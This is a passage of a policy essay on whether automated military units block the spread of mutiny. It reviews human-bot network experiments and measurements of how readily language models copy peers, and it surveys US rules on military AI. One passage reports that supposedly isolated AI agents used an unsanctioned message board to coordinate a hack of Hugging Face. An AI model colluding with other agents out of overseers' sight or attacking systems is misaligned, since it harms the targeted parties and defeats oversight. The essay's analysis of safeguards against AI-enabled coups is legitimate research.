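*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on where to put machines in a human network. Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and arranged them in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours, could change it at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two neighbours had the same colour, and players earned more the sooner it did so.

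In most sessions, three bots took the places of three people without the others knowing. Shirado and Christakis put the bots in the positions with the most ties, in those with the fewest, or at random. The bots normally picked the colour least common among their neighbours, but in some sessions they chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers called this randomness noise, so the noise level was 0, 10 or 30 per cent. They ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of position and noise level, and another 30 with only people.

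Groups of people alone solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Bots clearly improved on this only when they held the best-connected positions and acted at random 10 per cent of the time. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, with a median time of 103.1 seconds. Bots that acted at random equally often did not significantly help at the edge of the network or in randomly chosen positions. A little randomness helped because players often got stuck in arrangements that nobody could improve by changing only their own colour, and an occasional random choice by a well-connected bot let them get out.

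Testing nine versions makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If the bots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result as strong as the best one would appear about 13 per cent of the time. However, a test of all the versions together also found a difference among them.

The more relevant finding for a firebreak is that steady bots can make the people around them steadier. Well-connected bots without noise made the human players less erratic, while those with 30 per cent noise made even poorly connected players more erratic. In a separate experiment, Shirado and Christakis told another 340 people which positions were bots, and the results were not measurably different.

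But the game forced people to take the bots into account. A colour clash with a bot delayed everyone's payment just as a clash with a person did, whereas a soldier can ignore a machine without penalty. Everyone also wanted the same outcome, which is not true in a force close to mutiny. The central positions were hubs, so the experiment did not test bridges between groups.

In an extra version of the experiment, three well-connected positions kept the same colour throughout, which made them the closest thing to immune nodes. These groups did about as well as those with the slightly noisy bots. But Shirado and Christakis chose the fixed colours from a known solution for the whole network, and a commander would know much less than that about his soldiers.

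A later experiment tested the effect of setting an example separately from the effect of changing who is connected to whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played a 30-round game. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Among people alone, the share who paid fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent. Connecting each player to one bot that always paid did not materially change this decline, although the players didn't know it was a bot. So one constant good example among about five contacts was not enough to keep the group cooperating, even when it seemed to come from a person.

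Other bots in the same experiment offered players the chance to drop a neighbour who had not paid, and the share who paid rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. This also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. When bots instead introduced non-payers to payers, the share fell from 69.9 to 31.7 per cent. This is better evidence for machines that change who is in contact with whom than for machines that set an example. However, the players were dropping people who had cost them money, while a soldier may not want to lose touch with a friend who has refused an order.

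The wider research on how bots influence people is mixed. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, reviewed studies from several fields and concluded that bots influence opinions, behaviour and emotions compared with having no bots, but are "not necessarily more effective than humans". Bots with little direct influence can still have a large collective effect by being persistent, numerous and well placed. The review cites work in which well-placed "zealot" bots, which stick to one side, swing a vote.

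Much of this influence depends on people not knowing they are dealing with a bot. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, people cooperate less with bots they recognise, and in one study groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. In another study, people working on a series of problems copied solutions from humans more readily than from an algorithm. Small groups were also more likely than individuals to compete with robots and bully them, which gives some reason to doubt that a section of soldiers would adopt one as a comrade. Soldiers would normally know which member of their unit was a machine, though they might not know whether a voice on the radio was one.

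A newer experiment outside the laboratory found little influence from either people or bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot. Some awards praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral sense, and others said the recipient had won a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, including a group that received nothing, awards did not make people more active. Recipients were more likely to reply to the human account than to the bot.

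Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make people write less in the next twelve hours. Oda and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. Receiving a badge is also very different from serving beside a machine for a year.

A machine can affect a network without influencing anyone, by taking a place that a person would have had. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, call this "crowding-out". They simulated players on a grid who each had eight neighbours and imitated those with better results. When bots took too many places, they separated players from one another, and groups of cooperating players could not grow. The bots also altered the players' scores, so the simulation does not show the effect of lost contacts alone. But a soldier with a machine on either side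 has two fewer people to plan a refusal with, whatever he thinks of the machines.

### Machines that weigh what others do

A locked gate or a relay that follows fixed rules cannot detect a mutiny in the next garrison, and would work the same way if it could. People can break or reprogram it but not persuade it. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that most machines in today's social systems are fairly simple and resist peer influence. The assumption of immunity is reasonable for machines like these.

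An automated unit that did more of a soldier's or dispatcher's job would have to interpret orders, reports and conversations, including information about what other people are doing. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, measured how strongly language models respond to what others are doing. GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each repeated two experiments previously done with people. In one, participants chose which policy on capturing carbon emissions to support, if any. In the other, they chose which messaging app to switch to, if any. Every option came with the percentage of peers who already supported or used it.

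Feng and colleagues calculated a threshold for each participant as

*τ* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *γ*.

Here *U*₀ is how much the participant values leaving things as they are, *U* is how much he values the new option for itself, and *γ* is how much unanimous support from his contacts would add. If *U*₀ is 5, *U* is 3 and *γ* is 5, he adopts once 40 per cent of his contacts have. If *γ* is 10, he adopts at 20 per cent. The formula also describes immune nodes, participants who never adopt because they prefer the existing situation by at least as much as unanimous support could add. For them it gives a result of one or more.

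All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. When choosing between energy policies, people gave their peers' views about 13 per cent of the total weight, while GPT-3.5 gave them about 51 per cent. GPT-5 mini was an exception, at about 12 per cent, but its thresholds were still lower than people's. The result also held when Feng and colleagues shortened the background description or shuffled the options within each question.

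They then used the measured thresholds to simulate adoption in 18 friendship networks from American schools. When 1 per cent of members, chosen at random, were the first adopters and GPT-3.5 agents filled 20 per cent of positions, energy policies received 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users. Adoption rose further as the share of agents increased, whichever model the agents used.

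An agent that follows a single example could let defection spread where a human soldier would have stopped it. Suppose that only one member of unit 1, number 20, has contacts in unit 2, and that he knows numbers 1 and 2 there. Each soldier defects only after seeing two others do so. If unit 1 defects, numbers 1 and 2 each see one defector and stay. Now suppose the agent replaces number 1, in the position where an immune machine would be most useful. The agent defects after seeing number 20 do so, number 2 then sees two defectors and joins, and the rest of unit 2 follows.

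This happens only if soldiers count the agent's defection as they would a comrade's. If they ignore it, number 2 still sees one defector and stays. A machine that soldiers take seriously is therefore a better firebreak while it obeys and a greater danger if it stops obeying. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people tend to treat machines well only when the machines are more human-like or when another person benefits. The machines most likely to count as comrades may therefore be those that can notice what the soldiers around them are doing, although a designer could in principle make a talkative machine that follows fixed orders.

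Feng and colleagues' results are weak evidence about whether machines would refuse orders. Each agent played a participant from the original study, with that person's age, education and income, and answered survey questions. Switching to a messaging app carries little risk even for a person, and no agent faced an order, a weapon or a punishment. A military system would also be trained and instructed to obey. That would raise *U*₀ in the formula, perhaps enough to make the system immune, though nobody appears to have measured this.

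Feng and colleagues also placed the agents at random, kept the networks fixed and assumed that people give artificial contacts as much weight as human ones. They note that people who recognise an agent may give its example less weight, or more weight in matters where they trust algorithms. They also suggest that language models may adopt a behaviour more readily than people do, because they take less account of cost, reputation and uncertainty. If so, the threat of a court martial might not restrain such an agent.

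Agents could also influence one another, and separating them may not prevent it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 700 of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined.

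### The people behind the machines

Even a machine that nobody can persuade to defect depends on people to repair it, supply it with power or fuel, and tell it what to do, and those people can refuse.

Suppose one unit of 20 technicians maintains the machines in all 100 units of the line and, like the others, falls once two of its members refuse. The chance that the technicians' unit falls is about 26 per cent if 5 per cent of soldiers refuse whatever others do, and about 61 per cent if 10 per cent do. The machines would not all fail that day, and a broken machine at a bridge still cannot defect or pass on a message. But sooner or later a commander would have to leave the machine's job undone or restore the bridge by giving the job to a soldier.

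Maintenance can also create new ties. Suppose the same two technicians visit every unit and get to know a few soldiers in each. If both technicians defect, those soldiers have the two examples they need to defect themselves, and defection spreads through every unit, however well placed its machines are. Sending a different pair to each unit would avoid this but require 200 technicians, the same as the number of machines if each unit had two.

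An operator who controls machines from a distant headquarters does not share the soldiers' meals or hear their complaints, and may feel less of the pull that leads them to defect. But he may control many machines. If each of 100 operators controls one machine and has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the regime loses five machines on average and will almost certainly lose at least one. If five operators control 20 machines each, the average loss is the same, but there is a 77 per cent chance of losing none and a 23 per cent chance of losing 20 or more.

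Soldiers may also judge a machine by the people who control it. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe how Wikipedia's editors respond to the bots that police the site. Editors mostly challenge the rules that the bots enforce, which suggests that they see the bots as extensions of their owners. If soldiers think the same way, a machine's obedience could influence them, because it shows that an operator who could have refused is still obeying. A machine without an operator would give them no such evidence. Soldiers who despise a commander might likewise see his machine as one more reason to leave.

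Mutineers in unit 1 could also disconnect or seize a machine they cannot persuade, since they are armed and next to it. Disabling it would not bring unit 2 over, because nobody there would have seen another soldier defect. The mutineers would still have to go and persuade unit 2 in person, as French mutineers did when they walked between camps in 1917. Taking control of the machine would help them more than breaking it, particularly if it carries orders or weapons.

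Hacking differs from seizure because one successful attack may work on every machine with the same software. Suppose each machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mutiny. If the failures are independent, a cascade of defections has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through the next two machines. If one flaw disables all the machines together, the chance is 1 in 100, and no firebreak remains anywhere. Soldiers are less prone to this kind of shared failure because they differ in temperament and friendships, so they rarely all give way for the same reason at the same moment.

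Using several kinds of machine would reduce this risk. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an outage of ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. Other bots and human editors did not depend on that program, so they eventually caught up with the work, though more slowly than usual. In a force, each additional kind of machine would need its own technicians, operators and spare parts, so there would be more people whose refusal could stop the machines.

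## What the dispute means for limits on automated forces

In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, suggests that these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. People who want soldiers and police to remain able to refuse unlawful orders therefore have a reason to limit automation. Which limits they should seek depends on whether the number of automated units, their placement or public signals matter most.

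### A ceiling on the automated share

If numbers matter most, the obvious safeguard is a legal cap on the share of a force that can be machines. A ruler would then always need many people, and legislators would have an early warning when a force neared the cap.

Budgets give only a rough indication of how many potential refusers a force has lost. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was requesting $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million a year earlier, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But drones bought to fight abroad may not replace anyone who would face a crowd at home.

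Limiting machines by headcount could also understate their share of the work. If 100 machines each do the work of five soldiers and serve beside 900 soldiers, they make up 10 per cent of the force but do about 36 per cent of its work. A percentage limit may also allow too many machines in a large force. Five per cent of 100,000 is 5,000 machines, the equivalent of several battalions, which could be enough for a coup if other forces stayed out.

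If placement matters most, almost any realistic ceiling is too high to prevent firebreaks. Suppose the line of 100 units has one machine at the front of every tenth unit. Those ten machines fill half of one per cent of the 2,000 positions, and a mutiny that starts in one unit stops after about 200 soldiers have defected. A ceiling of 10 per cent would allow twenty times as many machines, so it would not prevent this arrangement, although unknown friendships and impatient soldiers would weaken the firebreaks.

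### Jobs to watch

Legislators who think placement matters most would therefore look at what machines do. Four functions stand out:

- **Dispatch.** A human dispatcher can decline to send a crew to break up a lawful protest.
- **Message relay.** A signals clerk can let through news that a commander wants held back.
- **Access to armouries.** Armourers can refuse to arm a unit for an unlawful operation. If a headquarters controls the locks remotely, it can disarm every garrison without asking them.
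- **Links between units.** Drivers, clerks and liaison officers bring soldiers from different units together.

A rule could require that these jobs still be done by people with the power to refuse, but one person in each job may not be enough, because a warning is more likely to get out when more people handle it.

Inspectors could instead check how many soldiers in each unit still deal with soldiers in neighboring units. But they would have to record who knows whom, which is the information a regime would need to place its firebreaks well. Protecting certain jobs from automation avoids this danger because it requires no information about soldiers' relationships.

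### Information that soldiers share

If public signals matter most, soldiers need news that their commanders do not control. Radios, personal phones and independent media would protect their ability to refuse orders better than any rule about automated units. Armies sometimes have good reasons to take phones away, so a legal protection would probably have to allow short phone bans in combat but forbid them when troops police their own country.

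Access alone may not be enough, since each soldier also has to know that the others have heard the same thing. A public court ruling that an order is unlawful could create this shared knowledge better than private messages to individual soldiers. Soldiers would all learn at once that refusal has legal support, though not whether others will act on it.

A ceiling on the automated share still matters if a broadcast persuades every soldier to refuse, because it limits how many machines the ruler has left.

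### Forethought's proposals

In 2025, Forethought proposed several rules to prevent coups, but did not consider how defection spreads. It said developers should train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also said no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to seize power, so orders should pass through several officials or need their joint approval, perhaps with a judicial veto. It recommended that governments use several independent developers, so that one company's hidden loyalties could not affect every system.

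The 2026 post adds a cap on the autonomous force that any one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside a set area. It also recommends logging government use of AI, reporting suspicious behaviour by AI systems to oversight bodies, and letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. For citizens, it suggests better tools for checking information and communicating privately. Forethought concedes that these would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology.

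| Proposal | View it mainly addresses | Effect on an unarmed relay between units |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the autonomous force one person commands | Numbers | Probably none, because the relay uses no force |
| Geofencing | Numbers | None if the relay stays in its barracks |
| Several independent developers | None directly | Different relays could still obey the same commander |
| Approval by several officials | Numbers, and placement if it covers message filters | One commander could not change the filter alone |
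| AI that follows the law | Numbers and placement | The relay might refuse an unlawful order to block messages |
| Logging and flagging | Placement | Overseers could discover the blocking, perhaps too late |
| Tools for information and private communication | Public signals | Soldiers could bypass the relay if they had the tools |

Buying automated units from several developers makes a hidden loyalty less dangerous, but it also makes firebreaks more dependable for whoever commands them, because the units are less likely to share a flaw.

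Law-following AI is the only proposal that would change how a machine in a bridge position behaves. But the law usually forbids mutiny, so a law-following relay might block soldiers from urging one another to disobey unless it could tell that the order was unlawful. Forethought admits it is unclear how AI systems should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims. Soldiers are likely to face that problem when a president and a parliament disagree over whether martial law is valid.

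Logs are also limited by time. A committee that read the logs a month after a mutiny could punish the unlawful blocking of messages, but it would be too late to deliver them. Whistleblowers could act sooner, and they could reach Congress without going through another unit.

### What American rules cover

No American law, military directive or contract term from 2025 or 2026 appears to limit the automation of dispatch, message relays or armouries as such. The closest rules cover weapons, contracts with AI companies and government decisions about individuals.

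The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. It would probably cover an armed sentry robot, but it would not cover a program that only decides which messages pass between two garrisons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more of the command network under the directive, but not a message relay that has no part in a strike.

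On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no replacement appears to have been made public by early December. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which gives a lawyer some basis for arguing that a machine need not obey an order with an unlawful purpose. But the memorandum does not require machines to refuse such orders, name anyone to judge whether an order is lawful, or create rights that a soldier could enforce in court. It also bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, but does not settle whether a filter on official military channels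 would count as censorship.

Another provision reduces the number of people who could refuse. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company therefore could not withdraw a model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. The rule also prevents a company from switching off an army's machines to help a coup.

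The memorandum tells agencies to use several AI suppliers, as Forethought recommended, though its stated reason is to avoid depending on one vendor. But contract terms have become less restrictive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Pentagon policy adopted in January requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. Neither safeguard concerned relays or dispatch, but the dispute shows that a supplier can do little to impose limits the customer does not want.

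Congress has considered firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down. It would also require records of how the systems select targets, and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. These terms would keep people who could refuse orders close to the weapons. But the draft does not cap the number of lethal autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of them. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July, eight days after a vote to open debate failed in the Senate.

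The Pentagon plans a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star leader. How much of the autonomous force that officer would control is still unsettled. Giving the officer a large share would go against Forethought's advice to distribute control, unless other officials also had to approve the orders.

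The closest rule for federal law enforcement is Department of Homeland Security Directive 139-08, revised in September 2026. It forbids officials to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures, so someone who could refuse must still take part in the decision. That ban might not cover a system that only chooses which officers to send, but the directive also requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as safety or civil rights.

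According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He adds that the officer can grant waivers without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress.

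Rules without waivers can also fail if nobody enforces them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten Pentagon AI projects followed a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Some projects were in early stages, so the answers may improve, but a guideline on signals software would probably face the same problems.

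### The case against limits

Automated relays and guards have ordinary uses. Relays help armies send messages quickly and securely, and a machine can watch a fence at night without tiring or putting a sentry at risk. A ban on automated relays would be unworkable because every modern radio and computer network relays messages automatically. A narrower rule could cover software that decides which of soldiers' messages to deliver based on their content. But that rule would also cover filters against malware and leaks, so it would need exceptions, and a regime could disguise a political filter as one of them.

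A force that can contain a mutiny can also contain a coup against an elected government. If the soldiers of unit 1 are plotters, and others join them as they would join a mutiny, a machine at the front of unit 2 stops the plot for the same reason that it stops a refusal to shoot. A government that fears its own officers could reasonably want this protection, and strict limits on automated links would deny it to them.

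This defence is weaker against coups from the top ranks, which Singh found succeed most often, because generals can give orders to machines as well as soldiers. Plotters who take command would also benefit if firebreaks stopped loyal units from encouraging one another to resist. In South Korea the orders came from the elected president, so firebreaks would have helped him against the commanders who refused. A country's choice should therefore depend partly on whether it has more to fear from its junior officers or from the people who command them.

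Requiring several officials and a judge to approve any restriction on contact between units would keep some of the protection against plotters. But a coup can be over in a night, and a government that had to wait for their approval might lose. If the government could act first and seek approval within a day, it could still stop many plots, but it could also isolate soldiers for long enough to end a short mutiny.

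Limits also bind only the states that keep them. The rulers most likely to order troops to fire on crowds are the least likely to accept limits, and a democracy that limits its machines may face an enemy that does not. Forethought acknowledges that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and favours safeguards that do not significantly reduce a force's capability. Keeping people in a few dispatch rooms and signals offices should reduce capability less than capping the number of armed drones.

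A rule about which jobs may be automated would also be harder to verify than a limit on the number of weapons, so an international agreement could probably enforce the limit more easily. Foreign governments can detect large numbers of armed machines from satellite images and budgets, but they would have little chance of seeing that software had replaced the clerks in a signals office. In a democracy, a legislative committee could inspect those offices in private, since publishing a list of automated links would show plotters and foreign enemies where to attack.
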